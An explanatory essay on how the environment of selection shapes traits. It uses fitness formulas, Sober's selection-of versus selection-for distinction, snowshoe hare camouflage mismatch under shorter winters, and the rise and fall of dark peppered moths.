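# What an optimised system is optimised for: how the environment of selection shapes organisms and artefacts

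## How selection fits a trait to an environment

Sea turtles bury their eggs on beaches, and the hatchlings mostly crawl to the sea at night. They head in the brightest direction they can see. On an undeveloped beach this takes them to the sea, because the open horizon under the moon and stars is brighter than the dunes and plants inland. If a hotel is the brightest thing in view, they crawl towards it instead, and some dry out or are eaten by predators before they find the water. These hatchlings are behaving normally, following the same rule that brought their ancestors to the sea, but the hotel's lights have changed which direction is brightest.

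The rule came about through selection. A *selecting process* is any process that produces variants, scores them, and keeps or copies the ones that score better. The *score* is whatever determines which variants stay. In natural selection, it is the number of offspring an organism leaves. A dog breeder scores puppies by eye, a committee scores prototypes by voting, and a training algorithm scores a computer program by a numerical reward.

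The *selection environment* is the set of conditions in which scoring took place, which for the turtles means dark beaches. The *present environment* is the set of conditions in which the organism or artefact now lives or works. The *target* is the set of trait values that score best in a given environment. When the selection and present environments differ, a trait may fail to do what selection kept it for, and that failure is a *mismatch*. A mismatch often arises through a *cue*, the signal a trait responds to. Hatchlings respond to brightness, which indicated the sea on dark beaches, but a lamp on a terrace can make the brightest direction a different one from the sea.

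Selection preserves variants that do better without preserving the reason they do better. Hatchlings that crawled towards the light reached the water more often than hatchlings that crawled at random, so later generations inherited the crawl. They did not inherit the information that the crawl was useful for reaching water, or a check that stops the crawl if no surf appears. Such a check could evolve only where hatchlings without it did worse, and on beaches without artificial light they would rarely have done so. Where the light is always over the sea, the rules "go to the light" and "go to the sea" produce the same crawl, so selection cannot favour one over the other. The difference between them first matters when somebody switches on a lamp away from the sea.

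### The score as a formula

Biologists often describe the fit between a trait and an environment with a bell-shaped curve:

W = exp(−(z − θ)² / 2ω²)

Here z is the value of the trait, say the thickness of an animal's coat, and θ (theta) is the best value in that environment. W is the score, which reaches its maximum of 1 when z equals θ. Because the difference between z and θ is squared, a coat that is too thick lowers the score as much as one that is too thin by the same amount. The tolerance is ω (omega), and the larger it is, the less a given difference lowers the score.

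Suppose that the best coat thickness is 10, in whatever units, that every animal has a coat of exactly 10, and that ω is 2. Every animal scores 1. Then the climate changes and the best thickness becomes 13, so every coat is 3 units off. The square of 3 is 9 and twice the square of ω is 8, so each animal's score falls to exp(−9/8), or about 0.32, although its coat has not changed. A shift of 1 would have lowered the score by only 12 per cent, because the curve is nearly flat at the top and steep further down. Tolerance matters as much as distance. With ω at 4, the same shift of 3 leaves a score of about 0.75, and with ω at 1 it leaves about 0.01.

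The change in climate moves the target but leaves the scoring rule the same, and this changes which variants selection favours. An animal with a coat of 11 used to score 0.88, a little worse than its neighbours. After the change it scores 0.61 against their 0.32, nearly twice as well. If such animals make up one in a hundred of the population, breed true, and leave offspring in proportion to their score, they are in the majority after eight generations. The population changes quickly, but only through its descendants. The neighbours that were alive when the climate changed keep their coats and go on scoring 0.32. An artefact that nobody redesigns has no descendants, so its mismatch lasts as long as the artefact does.

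The curve is a simplification, because too much of a trait need not be as harmful as too little, and some traits do not vary along a scale. Anyone using it also has to assume that the trait on the horizontal axis is the one that affects the score, which is often uncertain.

### Traits as products of past conditions

If the environment can change while a trait stays the same, then the trait has to be explained by the environment in which it was selected. Two papers from 1990 drew this conclusion in its strongest form. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that present conditions do not explain the present design of organisms at all. An organism's genes are fixed at conception, and the selection that assembled them happened earlier, without foresight. Selection today shapes future organisms. So when a trait works well now, it does so because the present happens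 to resemble the past in the ways the trait depends on. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, reached the same conclusion from the meaning of the word, arguing that to call a trait an adaptation is to make a claim about its history. The human taste for sugar, for example, is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today.

Both papers opposed a view held by many students of behaviour, who explained what people and animals do by how it currently contributes to *inclusive genetic fitness*, a measure of how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and through help to relatives. The biologist Austin Hughes had written in 1987 that appealing to past advantage was a weak method, because widespread behaviours affect fitness now and biologists should explain them by those effects. A year later, Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social systems comes from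 applying a single underlying rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. This approach is attractive in practice because researchers can count children, whereas they cannot directly observe how people behaved in the Pleistocene.

Tooby and Cosmides argue against it with a case from the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from their earliest years and, as adults, showed little sexual interest in one another. This is odd in terms of present fitness, because they passed over suitable partners who were close at hand. The proposed explanation is a mechanism named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, in which long and close contact in early childhood dampens later attraction. Among foragers, children who grew up together were often brothers and sisters, so the mechanism kept relatives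 from inbreeding. In the kibbutz, the same contact triggered it between children who were not related. A researcher who insists on a present benefit has to find one, and Tooby and Cosmides give an example of what could be proposed, that perhaps strangers are easier to deceive than childhood companions and so make better mates. They object that someone can always think of a story like that. The kibbutz case depends on the evidence for the mechanism, which they themselves call "putatively" typical of the species, but their argument does not depend on this case, because the hatchlings would support it equally well.

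They also argued that no organism could carry a general rule of the form "maximise your fitness", which Symons compared to a chess program whose only instruction is "win". Fitness lies in the future, so an animal cannot observe it when it acts and has to rely on cues. A cue is informative only where it reliably accompanies some outcome. Across all possible environments, every cue accompanies every outcome equally often, so an animal with a rule built for all of them could not rely on any cue and would decide at random.

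This rules out a perfectly general maximiser, but it has less force against a fairly general one. Paul Turke, whose essay both papers answer, had proposed that human consciousness, which can run through scenarios, evolved to deal with social conditions that keep changing. Tooby and Cosmides granted that planning lets people survive in more places, but replied that a plan needs a goal, and that people recognise goals by cues that selection favoured in the past. Sweetness, for example, once went with nourishment. Saccharin is sweet but not nourishing, and however cleverly a person plans to get something sweet, the planning starts from the old cue. I think the reply succeeds against the claim that planners track fitness as such, though it leaves open how far planning can correct for a cue once somebody has discovered that it is misleading.

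On this view, an organism is an *adaptation executer*. It carries out traits that increased fitness in the past, and does not aim to maximise its own fitness. Tooby and Cosmides write that it "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Symons added that natural selection has no aims for its products either, so the goal of maximising fitness is present "neither in the design nor in the designer".

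Tooby and Cosmides define the past environment as a statistical composite of all the conditions that affected a given trait while selection was shaping it, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they mattered for fitness, rather than as a particular savannah at a particular date. A trait that fits this composite well may not be the best one for any single generation. Suppose, in the formula, that the best coat thickness alternates between 8 and 12 from one generation to the next, with ω at 2 as before. A line of animals with coats of 8 scores 1 in one generation and 0.14 in the next, for a product of 0.14. A line with coats of 10 scores 0.61 both times, for a product of 0.37, so selection favours the coat of 10 even though it is never the best coat in either generation.

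Each trait has its own composite. The conditions that shaped the eye differ from those that shaped language, and Symons points out that two primate species may have evolved in the same trees and yet be adapted to different features of them. He calls an environment novel for a species if at least one feature the species is adapted to now lies outside that feature's long-term range. By this definition a hotel beach is novel because of its lamps, but its sand and gravity are familiar, so a hatchling still digs its way out as well as ever.

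Mismatch is a property of individual traits, so an organism's overall reproductive success is a poor guide to it. Tooby and Cosmides observe that the human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, while living in surroundings that were new in many ways. They attribute the growth largely to better food production and public health. Gains that large could hide the failure of many other traits, and counting offspring would not show which traits had failed.

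### Selection of and selection for

In the coat example, we assumed that thickness caused the differences in score. A toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober described in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) illustrates how that assumption can be wrong. The toy, which belonged to his young son, is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs. Each disc has holes, large in the top disc and smaller in each one below. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sends each ball down until it reaches holes too small for it. The smallest balls end up at the bottom, and they also happen to be the only green ones.

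The toy sorts balls by size, but the small balls are green, so somebody who looked only at the bottom of the cylinder might conclude that it sorts by colour. The process gathers green balls, so there has been *selection of* green balls. But there has been *selection for* small size alone, because size is the property that caused the balls to fall. If one paints a large ball green and a small one red and shakes the toy again, the red one falls and the green one stays up, which shows that size is the property selected for. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later denied that biologists can draw this distinction for natural selection, and Sober defended it against them.

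The toy doesn't change any of the balls. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, retells Sober's second illustration of this feature, a classroom in which every child can read at third-grade level. We could explain this child by child, saying that Sam's father helped him with his first book and that a teacher taught Aaron to spell. Or we could say that the school admits only children who read at that level. The second explanation accounts for the make-up of the class, even though no child learned anything by being admitted.

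Luque objects that both pictures show selection as a filter, when selection can happen without removing anything. In his computer game, a blue ball and a red ball copy themselves on an open screen. The blue balls triple each generation and the red ones double. No ball disappears, yet by the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones. Colour determines the rate of copying, so there is selection for being blue. Size plays no part, because all the balls are the same size. This is a fair correction to the toy as a picture of evolution, but it doesn't affect the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, which Luque keeps.

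The same puzzle is more complicated in living things. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* discusses a laboratory study by Candolin (2004) of the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an insect whose males shake their palae, the broad, claw-like segments on their forelegs, in front of females. Under female choice, males with large palae mated more, and so did males with large bodies. But body size had no significant effect of its own. Large males mated more because they tended to have large palae. In Sober's terms, there was selection for large palae and selection of large bodies.

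Candolin also studied competition, in which males try to break up one another's attempts to mate. Here large bodies helped and large palae were a hindrance. Yet males with large and small palae mated about equally often, because large palae mostly belonged to large males, whose size made up for the hindrance. A simple count of matings would have suggested that pala size made no difference. Candolin could detect its effect only with a statistical method that estimates the effect of each trait while holding the other constant. Counting matings can therefore make a trait seem to matter when it has no effect, as with body size under female choice, and can also hide a trait's substantial effect.

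### How a trait can mislead an observer

A trait may look useless or harmful because the environment has changed. This happened to the hatchlings, and in the formula it means that θ has moved while z has stayed the same. An observer can check this by restoring the old conditions, or finding a place where they survive, and seeing whether the trait works again, as the hatchlings' trait does on a dark beach.

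The trait may instead have come along with another one. Jeler describes a flour beetle, *Gnatocerus cornutus*, in which some males grow enlarged jaws and win more fights and matings. Large jaws go with a small abdomen, and females in these families inherit the small abdomen without the jaws. They have less room for eggs and leave fewer offspring over their lives. There need never have been an earlier habitat in which a small abdomen was good for females, because the benefit went to their brothers. An observer who looks for such a habitat has put the wrong trait in the place of z in the formula.

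A trait can also seem poorly fitted because the observer is wrong about what was being scored. A breeder might say that he breeds sheepdogs for herding but keep the puppies with the handsomest coats. After twenty generations the dogs look beautiful but herd badly. Their environment has not changed, and they suit the score they actually faced very well. The observer's W is wrong because he took it from what the breeder said. Similarly, anyone who assumes that contests between male water boatmen settle everything will see the large pala as only a handicap, because they have left the females out of the score. A record of which variants stayed and which went helps here, and even an honest statement of purpose is no substitute for it.

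A single trait can mislead in more than one of these ways at once, and the remedies differ. If the hotel turns off its lamps, the next hatchlings will head for the sea. Moving the female beetle to another habitat would not give her room for more eggs. Better pasture would not improve the sheepdogs' herding either, and the breeder would have to change how he chooses puppies.

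## Snowshoe hares that turn white without snow

The snowshoe hare (*Lepus americanus*) lives in the forests of Canada and the northern and mountainous United States. Its coat is brown in summer and white in winter. It digs no burrow and makes little effort to hide in vegetation. By day it sits still and runs only when danger is close, so it depends on predators not seeing it. Predators cause 85 to 100 per cent of hare deaths. A white coat hides a hare on snow but makes it stand out on bare ground, and as winters shorten, hares spend more days white when there is no snow.

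### How day length sets the coat

A hare changes colour by shedding one coat and growing another, because it cannot recolour hair that has already grown. *Snowshoe hares display limited phenotypic plasticity to mismatch in seasonal camouflage* (Zimova, Mills and colleagues, 2014) found that this took about 40 days in either direction at two sites in western Montana. A hare that began to moult only at the first snow would be brown on a white background for weeks, so it needs a signal that comes well before the snow, such as the shortening of the days.

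According to the review *Melatonin and Seasonal Synchrony in Mammals*, the pineal gland in the brain produces the hormone melatonin at night, and does so for longer when nights are longer. Melatonin acts on the hypothalamus and the pituitary gland, which then release the hormones that time seasonal changes. Twenty-one species of birds and mammals turn white for the winter. In *Function and underlying mechanisms of seasonal colour moulting in mammals and birds*, Zimova, Hackländer and colleagues (2018) concluded that day length is the main driver of the timing in all these groups. Temperature and snow can speed up or slow down the moult a little, but it starts whether or not snow has fallen.

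This worked because snow used to arrive at about the same day length each year. Suppose that snow settles on 20 November in an average year, sometimes a week earlier or later, and that hares finish turning white on that date. In most years they are the wrong colour for a few days at most. A hare could hardly do better, because it has to start in October, when the weather is a poor guide to when snow will settle. Now suppose that the average date moves to 11 December. The best date in the scoring formula moves with it, but the days shorten as before, so the hare still finishes turning white on 20 November and, in an average year, is white on brown ground for three weeks.

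The response to day length differs from place to place, which suggests that selection has adjusted it to local snow. Of the two Montana sites, Gardiner is about twice as high as Seeley Lake and has snow from late October until May, while Seeley Lake has snow from December to April. Hares at Gardiner began their autumn moult one to two weeks earlier than those at Seeley Lake, and their spring moult a month later. Gardiner is 240 kilometres further south, so a more northern location does not explain the difference.

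### What a week in the wrong colour costs

Zimova, Mills and Nowak (2016), in *High fitness costs of climate change-induced camouflage mismatch*, measured how much being the wrong colour affects a hare's survival. They radio-collared 136 hares at Seeley Lake and 50 at Gardiner, and checked weekly between 2009 and 2012 which were alive. Predators killed 124 of the 186. Another 24 died of other causes or too soon after capture to count, 17 left the area or had collars that failed, and 21 were still alive at the end.

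The team also tried to find and photograph each hare once a week. One observer judged from the photographs how much of the coat was white, in steps of 20 percentage points. The team estimated the snow cover within ten metres of each resting hare in the same way, and averaged these estimates over the site. For weeks when they didn't see a particular hare, they estimated its colour from an S-shaped curve fitted to the sightings they had. *Colour contrast* is the difference between the percentage of white in the coat and the percentage of snow on the ground, regardless of which is larger. A hare that is 90 per cent white at a site with 20 per cent snow has a contrast of 70, as does one that is 20 per cent white at a site with 90 per cent snow. The team called a hare mismatched if its contrast was at least 60, because it then plainly stood out. Since the snow figure is an average for the whole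 site, a white hare on the last patch of snow counts as mismatched even though it is well hidden.

They related contrast to survival with this equation:

log(φ / (1 − φ)) = b₀ + b₁x + c

Here φ (phi) is a hare's chance of surviving the week, and x is its contrast, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of surviving. The term b₀ sets the average level of survival, and c allows for some hares being better survivors than others. The estimate for b₁ was −0.95, so complete contrast multiplies the odds by about 0.39. A hare that matched its background had a 0.96 chance of surviving the week, compared with 0.92 at a contrast of 0.6 and 0.89 at a contrast of 1.

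The paper puts the drop in weekly survival at "up to 7%". The drop from 0.96 to 0.89 is 7 percentage points, or 7.3 per cent of 0.96. These two readings of "7%" nearly agree only because weekly survival is close to 1. The risk of dying in a given week nearly triples, from 4 per cent to 11 per cent.

The effect of mismatch on survival compounds over time. Over four weeks, a matched hare has a 0.85 chance of surviving and a completely mismatched one has a 0.63 chance, or 74 per cent of the matched hare's. A hare with a contrast of 60 over the same period has 84 per cent of the matched hare's chance.

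These figures are uncertain. The 95 per cent credible interval for b₁ runs from −1.82 to −0.035, so the true effect could be nearly twice the estimate or close to zero. Mismatch was rare during the study, averaging less than a week per hare per year, and the figure for complete contrast comes from extending the fitted curve over the whole range.

The season could also distort the result, because contrast arises in spring and autumn, when hares near Seeley Lake survive less well than in summer and winter. The equation has no term for the time of year. In a second analysis, Zimova and colleagues compared each hare's contrast with the average for all hares in the same week, and found that those with more contrast still survived less well. The season therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may have inflated the 7 per cent figure.

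### From one hare to a population

To project the drop in survival into the future, the team combined it with snow forecasts for their sites. They assumed that moult dates would stay the same, counted the extra weeks that hares would be mismatched in shorter winters, and lowered survival in each of those weeks by the amount for a contrast of 60. They applied this to the yearly survival of the collared hares and to a growth model based on an earlier study of hares near Seeley Lake, from 1999 to 2002.

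| Period and emissions | Extra mismatched weeks a year | Chance of surviving a year | Population after one year, for every 100 hares |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0 | 9.3% | 115 |
| 2030–2059, medium-low | 2.7 | 8.5% | 105 |
| 2030–2059, high | 3.7 | 8.2% | 102 |
| 2070–2099, medium-low | 4.3 | 8.0% | 100 |
| 2070–2099, high | 8.4 | 7.0% | 88 |

The population shrinks only in the last row, at a rate that would halve it in between five and six years. With medium-low emissions, it has stopped growing by the end of the century but holds steady.

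The projection assumes that the moult and the hares' reproduction stay the same, and it leaves out changes among predators. It also applies a reduction in survival measured in one group of hares to another group that survived better to begin with. It underestimates how fast hares with a contrast above 60 would die. But if the true weekly reduction in survival is near the low end of the credible interval, the decline in the last row largely disappears.

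### Whether hares adjust

A hare could avoid much of the harm by moulting later when the snow is late, or by behaving differently when its coat is the wrong colour. Zimova and colleagues looked for both in a 2014 study. The autumn moult at Gardiner happened on the same dates in years with very different snow, and none of the six hares they followed through two autumns shifted its moult by more than ten days.

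The spring moult was more flexible. Snow lay about a month longer in 2011 than in 2012, and hares finished turning brown 19 days later. That comparison is based on few animals, because predators killed 16 of the 19 collared hares at Gardiner in April and early May of 2012. Using pooled data from both sites, the team estimated that going from full snow cover to bare ground moved the end of the moult by only three days.

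To test whether hares behaved differently when their coats didn't match the ground, the researchers walked towards resting hares at half a metre a second and measured how close they got before the hare ran. They scored how much of its body the vegetation hid. They also compared the snow at the resting spot with the snow in eight slices of the surrounding circle, to see whether hares chose ground of their own colour. They found no evidence that hares compensated for a mismatch by running sooner, hiding better or moving to ground that matched their coats. Willow ptarmigan, which are grouse that also turn white, do feed on ground that matches their plumage, even where the food is poorer.

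The same difference between the seasons appears in Japan. Chaudhary, Morimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal Coat Colour Moult and Mismatch in Ezo Mountain Hares*, used camera traps in a park on Hokkaido to compare 2021 with 2024. Snowmelt reached its halfway point on 7 April 2021 and 16 April 2024, and the spring moult began on 4 April and 12 April respectively. The autumn moult began on 3 November in both years, and the hares finished turning white about four weeks before lasting snow in 2021 and about three weeks before it in 2024. Individual hares were not identifiable on camera, so the difference in spring does not prove that individuals adjust their timing. If they do, a likely reason they adjust in spring but not in autumn is that the snow their coats should match is already on the ground when the spring moult begins, whereas the autumn moult begins before there is any.

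Evidence from the Yukon, in north-western Canada, is harder to interpret. Ghimirey, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal coat-colour moulting phenology of snowshoe hares in a Yukon boreal forest*, analysed 6,126 camera observations from 2016 to 2022. The autumn moult began between 28 September and 3 October every year, with no trend towards later dates, and mismatch tended to increase. But the average whiteness of the hares in autumn fell from 58 per cent in 2016 to 36 per cent in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed moult. Hare numbers were falling towards the low point of their ten-year cycle, and observations dropped from 1,965 in 2017 to 57 in 2022, so the later averages are based on much less data.

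A longer record from the same region also suggests a change. *Does coat colour influence survival?* (Oli, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) used data on 4,494 hares trapped between 1977 and 2020. The average whiteness of hares caught in September and October fell by about half a percentage point a year, or some 21 points overall. This could be evolution, or warmer autumns could be slowing the moult. Evolution is the less obvious explanation, because hares that were whiter in autumn survived the following winter better. If that were the only selection on the coat, autumn coats should have become whiter.

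### Where the white coat still pays

A hare that turns white also grows thicker fur, and its resting metabolism falls by up to 20 per cent. Biologists who collared 347 hares in the south-western Yukon between 2015 and 2018 found that these changes can matter more than camouflage. In autumn, white hares on bare ground had an 86.5 per cent lower risk of death than hares that matched the ground. The estimate comes from only 34 deaths, and its confidence interval runs from about 32 to 97 per cent, but even the low end is a reduction in risk, whereas the Montana study found an increase.

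The biologists attribute the benefit to shorter feeding times. A hare in its summer coat burns extra energy to stay warm when the temperature is below freezing, while a hare in its winter coat does so only below about −10 °C. Motion sensors on some of the collars showed that between those temperatures the white hares fed for 17 to 77 minutes less a day, and a hare that feeds less is exposed to predators for less time. This seems a small reduction for an animal that feeds for more than twelve hours a day, and it is unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference in risk. The biologists acknowledged that something else may have contributed.

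The team found no benefit from mismatch in the milder Yukon spring. Mismatched hares died somewhat more often, but the difference was statistically significant only when the team lowered the threshold for mismatch to a contrast of 40.

The white coat and the thick fur come together, as large bodies and large palae do in water boatmen, so a count of deaths measures their combined effect. In Montana, autumn temperatures during the weeks when mismatch is possible range from about 3 to 17 °C. Thick fur helps a hare little there, and the danger of being visible outweighs that benefit. The two results are therefore compatible, and they imply that hares in the Yukon will lose their advantage if autumns there become warm enough.

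### Brown winters and evolutionary rescue

Some populations no longer turn white, including snowshoe hares along the Pacific coast, mountain hares in Ireland and the red grouse of Scotland, according to a 2018 review by Zimova and colleagues. Elsewhere, white and brown animals of the same species live side by side in winter, mostly where snow is scarce or unpredictable. In snowshoe hares the difference depends largely on a single pigment gene, *Agouti*, and the brown variant seems to have entered the species through interbreeding with black-tailed jackrabbits. Inland hares could stay brown without a new mutation, but the variant would have to reach them, and it would help only where winters had become mostly snowless.

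Least weasels in Poland's Białowieża Forest come in two forms, one that turns white in winter and one that stays brown. *Climate change is affecting mortality of weasels due to camouflage mismatch* (Atmeh, Andruszkiewicz and Zub, 2018) reports that lasting snow cover there fell from about 80 days a year to about 40 over half a century. White weasels made up a smaller share of those trapped after winters with less snow, although this pattern comes from only six years of trapping.

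To test whether predators could be responsible, the researchers reshaped toy mice from IKEA to look like weasels and set out white and brown ones in front of cameras. Foxes and other predators came across the models 138 times and noticed them 44 times. They noticed white models 32 times, always on bare ground, and brown models about equally often on bare ground (seven times) and on snow (five times). The researchers accept that live weasels may face much weaker selection, because a toy cannot run or slip under the snow and they counted sniffing as detection.

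A later moult would also not protect white weasels from Poland's midwinter thaws, which have become more frequent. Snow-free spells of about a month used to come once every 3.4 years and now come once every 1.9 years. A weasel that turned white at the right time in November cannot turn brown again when the snow melts in January, while a brown weasel already matches the bare ground.

Where winters stay snowy but become shorter, hares could keep the white coat but change when they grow and shed it. *Evolutionary rescue*, in which a declining population evolves fast enough to avoid extinction and recover, requires variation that offspring inherit. Among the collared hares in Montana, some were more than 50 percentage points whiter than others in the same population for about seven weeks a year. Nobody knows how much of this variation is genetic, though a few studies of captive hares suggest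 that much of it is.

How fast the molt dates could shift depends on their heritability, h², which is the share of the variation that passes to offspring. Breeders predict the response to selection with the formula R = h²S, where S is the difference in a trait's average between the animals that breed and the whole population before selection, and R is the resulting change in that average in the next generation.

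If emissions are high, hares are forecast to face nearly six more mismatched weeks each spring by late in the century. To avoid them, the spring moult would have to move about 41 days earlier over some 75 years, or a little over half a day a year. Hares live for about a year on average, so this is roughly the change needed in each generation. The hares that survive to breed each year would have to moult about one day earlier than the average hare if heritability is 0.5, or five or six days earlier if it is 0.1.

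One day seems small in a population whose moult timing varies by weeks. Five or six days would require much heavier selection, with predators killing many more of the late-moulting hares before they breed. Zimova and colleagues therefore expect rescue to depend on large populations that exchange animals with their neighbours. A small, isolated population could die out even while its moult was shifting in the right direction.

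## Peppered moths in soot and in clean air

The peppered moth (*Biston betularia*) flies at night and spends the day motionless on trees, where insect-eating birds look for it. The pale form, *typica*, is white with black speckles, and the dark form, *carbonaria*, is black all over. The difference comes from a single gene, which a moth inherits in two copies, one from each parent. The dark version is *dominant*, meaning that one copy is enough to make the moth black. Other versions of the gene produce intermediate forms.

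The best colour for peppered moths in industrial Britain changed from pale to dark and back to pale within about 150 years, whereas the best date for a hare to turn white has so far moved in only one direction.

### The rise and fall of the dark form

The first accepted record of a black peppered moth comes from Manchester in 1848. By 1895, 98 per cent of the peppered moths there were black. In the 1890s the entomologist J. W. Tutt proposed that birds had become more likely to eat pale moths than black ones because of pollution. Sulphur dioxide from burning coal had killed the lichens on the trees, and soot had blackened the bark, so pale moths that had been hard to see among the lichens now stood out.

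Britain began to clean its air in the 1950s, and as the lichens grew back, the dark form declined. The largest set of records comes from the Wirral, a peninsula near Liverpool, where black moths fell from 94.2 per cent of the population in 1959 to 2.7 per cent in 2002 (Cook and Turner, 2020, *Fifty per cent and all that*). At Madingley, near Cambridge, black moths fell from 12 per cent in 2001 to about 1 per cent in 2007. The American form of the moth went from over 90 per cent black in 1959 to under 20 per cent in 1995 at a reserve near Detroit. These changes are fast for a moth with one generation a year.

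### Kettlewell's two woods

Tutt's idea had little support at first, because most specialists doubted that birds ate many of these moths. In 1953 Bernard Kettlewell, a biologist at Oxford, released marked moths in a polluted wood in Birmingham and trapped the survivors on later nights. He recaptured 27.5 per cent of 447 dark moths and 13.1 per cent of 137 pale ones. In 1955 he repeated the experiment and added an unpolluted wood in Dorset, where he recaptured a larger share of the pale moths than of the dark ones.

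| Wood (1955) | Pale moths recaptured | Dark moths recaptured |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, polluted | 25.0% | 52.3% |
| Dorset, unpolluted | 12.5% | 6.3% |

Kettlewell also watched from a hide while the zoologist Niko Tinbergen filmed. In one Birmingham trial he put three moths of each form on a trunk and set out six new ones whenever all of one form had gone. A pair of redstarts ate 58 moths, 43 of them pale. In Dorset he saw birds eat 190 moths, of which 164 were dark.

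Kettlewell and other biologists found faults in his method. He had put moths on tree trunks, where several researchers believed wild moths rarely rest. He had released them in daylight, when a peppered moth settles within a few centimetres of where it lands, so they had not chosen their hiding places as they would after a night's flight. He had also released many moths at once on the same trees, which may have taught the birds to return there for food.

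Most of these faults would have made both forms easier to find, which could have raised the number of moths eaten but does not explain why the dark form did better in one wood and worse in the other. It is harder to dismiss the objection that Kettlewell probably brought the rarer form to each wood from elsewhere, since pale moths were scarce around Birmingham and dark ones were absent from the Dorset site. If the moths he brought in were weaker or settled in worse places, the rarer form would have done badly in both woods, which is what he found.

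By the 1990s many biologists had doubts. In 1998 the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that, for the time being, the moth no longer counted as a well-understood example of natural selection. Four years later the journalist Judith Hooper accused Kettlewell of fraud. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) call the charge groundless in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*.

### Majerus's garden

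Michael Majerus, a geneticist at Cambridge, designed an experiment to meet the objections and ran it from 2002 to 2007 in a one-hectare garden outside the city. While climbing the trees to set it up, he noted where wild moths were resting. Of the 135 he found, 52 per cent were on side branches, 35 per cent on trunks and 13 per cent among twigs. Trunks, where Kettlewell had released his moths, were therefore a normal resting place, though not the most common one.

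Each evening Majerus put one moth in each of 12 net sleeves, which he placed around branches chosen at random from about a hundred. The moths settled during the night, and he removed the sleeves before dawn. Four hours after sunrise he checked which moths were still there and counted any missing ones as eaten, because the moths rarely fly by day. He used moths from within five kilometres, released fewer than ten per hectare a night, and matched the proportion of dark moths to that in the local population.

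Majerus died in 2009 without publishing the results, and Cook and colleagues analysed them from the slides of a lecture he had given. Of the 4,522 pale moths, 963 (21 per cent) disappeared, compared with 100 of the 342 dark moths (29 per cent). After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 9.1 per cent lower than a pale moth's (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 15.7 per cent).

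Watching through binoculars, Majerus saw birds take only about a quarter of the missing moths, so most of the deaths are inferred. But the birds he saw belonged to nine species, from robins to magpies, and to explain the result, any other cause would have to remove black moths faster than pale ones from branches where both sat still. The wide interval around his estimate is a bigger limitation. Dark moths were becoming rare, and he released only 14 in the last year.

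The difference was roughly large enough to explain the decline. At Madingley the ratio of dark to pale moths shrank by about 35 per cent a year. A daily disadvantage of 9.1 per cent adds up to that in four or five days, and wild moths live for several days. The match is only rough because the Madingley percentages come from a graph and the last ones represent few black moths. Coyne changed his mind, and two days after the results appeared he wrote *the peppered moth story is solid* (2012) on his blog, Why Evolution Is True.

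### Moths as birds see them

All this work relied on people to judge which moths were well hidden, but birds have more types of colour receptor than people do and can see ultraviolet light. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, photographed 65 pale and 65 dark museum specimens, some from Kettlewell's collection, in visible and ultraviolet light. They photographed lichen and plain bark on living trees in the same way, then calculated how different each moth would look from each background to a bird. They expressed the result in units called *just noticeable differences*. At about 1, a bird could barely tell moth from background, and higher values mean a worse match.

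| Background | Pale moth: colour | Dark moth: colour | Pale moth: lightness | Dark moth: lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichen | 3.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Plain bark | 9.8 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 3.1 |

The pale moth matches lichen better in both colour and lightness. On plain bark, the two forms match the colour about equally badly, but the dark moth is closer in lightness. Walton and Stevens argue that birds find small objects mainly by lightness, which would make lightness more important than colour.

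They then pinned 500 artificial moths, with printed paper wings and pastry bodies, to lichen-covered trunks, mostly in Cornwall. After 48 hours the estimated chance of survival was 0.64 for pale models and 0.43 for dark ones, a third lower. The difference is 21 percentage points, although the paper describes it as a survival rate 21 per cent higher. The effect was larger than in Majerus's garden, perhaps because the artificial moths could not choose where to sit.

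Neither experiment tested moths on soot. Walton and Stevens chose not to apply any to bark, because nobody knows how thickly it lay or how rain spread it. The evidence that black moths survived better in polluted woods comes from earlier experiments, including Kettlewell's and one that J. A. Bishop published in 1972. Bishop compared predation at seven sites between Liverpool and rural north Wales. Birds took fewer dark moths than pale ones at the industrial end, and the dark form did progressively worse towards the countryside.

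### The mutation behind the dark form

In 2016 van't Hof, Campagne and colleagues, in *The industrial melanism mutation in British peppered moths is a transposable element*, identified the mutation that makes the moths black as a transposable element, a stretch of DNA that can move from one place in the genome to another. The element is about 22,000 letters long and had inserted itself into a gene called *cortex*. The team found it in 105 of 110 black moths and in none of 283 pale ones. The other five black moths probably belonged to the darkest of the intermediate forms.

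To find the insert that makes the moths black, the team had to distinguish *selection for* from *selection of*, as with Sober's toy. When black moths multiplied, they passed on the insert along with the DNA on either side of it, so many other differences became common too. The team began with 87 candidate differences between the dark sequence and three pale ones. They ruled out 86 because each was also found in at least one pale moth, so it could not be enough to make a moth black.

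The surrounding DNA also gives a rough date for the mutation. Each generation can swap parts of it for DNA from other moths, so the intact piece around the insert shortens with time. The most likely year is 1819, but the estimate is very uncertain, and half of the probability lies between 1681 and 1806. Before the bark turned dark, the mutation may have been present for a century or more in a few moths that birds found easily.

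How the insert blackens the wing is less clear than it seemed in 2016. Butterfly studies cited in *Optix and cortex/ivory/mir-193 again* suggest that the colour switch is *mir-193*, a small RNA molecule made near *cortex*, rather than *cortex* itself. In *The genetics and evolution of moth melanism*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) disabled *mir-193* in the tea geometrid, an Asian relative of the peppered moth that also has a dark form. More than half of the altered moths lost nearly all their black pigment. Nobody has yet done the same in the peppered moth. The insert would still be the mutation that birds selected, whichever nearby gene it acts through.

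### How long a colour takes to disappear

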